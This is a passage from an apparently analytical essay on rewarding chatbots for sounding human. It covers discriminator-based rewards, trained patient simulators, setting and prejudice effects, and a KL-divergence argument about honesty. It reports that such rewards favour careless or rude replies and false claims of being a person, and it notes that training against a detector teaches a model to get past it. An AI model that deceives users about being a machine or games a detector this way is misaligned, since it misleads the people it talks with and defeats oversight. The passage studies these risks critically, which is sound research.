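An agent that becomes one point curter and one point more careless gains 2.08 points, and another 0.43 if it asks fewer good questions. The original list of 32 also includes sharing personal experiences and avoiding talk about being an AI, but neither is in the final 16.

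The negative weights are surprising because GPT-5 had picked those traits as signs of a human. Each weight depends on the other traits in the regression, so it shouldn't be interpreted alone. The weights also depend on which machines took part, just as a discriminator's score depends on the agent it was trained against. If the chatbots in those tests asked more follow-up questions than the people did, asking them counts against a speaker.

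Hasan and colleagues used the reward to train models to play patients, which could help doctors practise difficult conversations. People playing the doctor found the trained model more human-like than the other models tested. Its win rate was 62%, compared with 54% for the same model before training and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. Impatience and typing errors may be realistic in a simulated patient, but the same reward would encourage the wrong behaviour in an assistant that answers patients' questions. Training mostly preserved scores on two tests of emotional intelligence, but Hasan and colleagues did not test safety.

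The setting of a conversation also affects its score. On conversations from a study of cancer care, human actors playing patients averaged −1.66 and an AI patient averaged −4.68. The reward ranked the two groups correctly, but a score below zero means "probably a machine", so it would misclassify the average actor. People playing patients don't talk like people texting a stranger in a guessing game. Similarly, a reward learned from Persona-Chat, where paid strangers were getting to know each other, will tend to score short, chatty, inquisitive replies as more human.

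Prejudice enters in the same way. Gros and colleagues' raters were uncomfortable with about 13% of the Reddit replies even when they imagined a person saying them. *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (2023) warns that human-like systems can reinforce gender stereotypes and narrow ideas of acceptable language. Cheng and colleagues found that texts with a more human-like tone scored as lower in status (a correlation of −0.80) and more feminine (0.47). Their measures of status and gender work like HumT, by comparing phrases such as "he demanded" and "he asked", so part of the correlation may come from the shared method. Still, the finding suggests that rewarding a chatbot for sounding human could also train it to sound more deferential and feminine.

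Retraining a discriminator doesn't remove prejudice and can strengthen the agent's incentive to express it. If 1% of human replies contain an insult and only 0.01% of the agent's do, an ideal discriminator gives an insult a 99% probability of being human. The reward for an occasional insult therefore grows as the agent's insults become rarer. Developers can filter the transcripts first, but this makes a user simulator less useful, because an assistant also needs to be tested on rude users.

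Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on a person's past messages to pass for that person is well suited to impersonation, fraud and social engineering. They recommend watermarks and better detectors. Detectors may protect less well than watermarks, because a discriminator is a detector, and training a model against one teaches the model to get past it.

### Resemblance as one term among several

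A human-likeness reward can keep an agent's language natural while other reward terms encourage truth, usefulness and safety, much as UserLM-2.0's reward combines naturalness with completing the task. This is a reasonable approach, but it depends on how well the other terms measure those qualities.

Suppose the human-likeness term is the log-odds of an ideal, constantly retrained discriminator. Its average is then minus the KL divergence from human talk. If it has weight $w$ and the other terms add up to $r$, the agent maximises

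$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_H),$$

and the best policy is proportional to $p_H\, e^{r/w}$. This is Yuan and colleagues' formula again, with $w$ in place of $\beta$. For an honest reply $h$ and a false one $f$ to the same message,

$$\frac{\pi(h)}{\pi(f)} = \frac{p_H(h)}{p_H(f)}\; e^{(r(h) - r(f))/w}.$$

Asked what they do for a living, people might be 10,000 times as likely to name a job as to write that they are a program. With $w = 1$, the honest reply must score 9.2 points higher on the other terms for the two to be equally likely, and 13.8 points higher for the agent to be honest 99% of the time. With $w = 0.1$, a gap of 1.4 points is enough for 99%. Adding a truth term may therefore do very little unless it outweighs resemblance where human replies are most misleading. If people never give the honest reply, no finite score will produce it.

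Multiplying avoids this contest. A reply that fails the check for false claims earns zero however human it sounds, so resemblance only decides among the replies that pass. The reward is therefore only as reliable as the check. Gros and colleagues trained classifiers to spot replies that a machine could not truthfully give. One of the best caught 84% of them, but only 41% of the replies it flagged were of this kind. The researchers considered the results too weak for a working product. Part of the problem was noise in the ratings, since even a perfect classifier would have agreed with the raters only 87% of the time. Current language models could probably do better, but training will favor false claims that the check misses, so accuracy on ordinary replies is not enough.

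The conflict is smaller if the transcripts already suit a machine. Gros and colleagues recommend telling the people who play the assistant that they are playing a machine, and telling raters that they are judging one. In MultiWOZ, where a person played a booking assistant, a machine could truthfully give the same replies.
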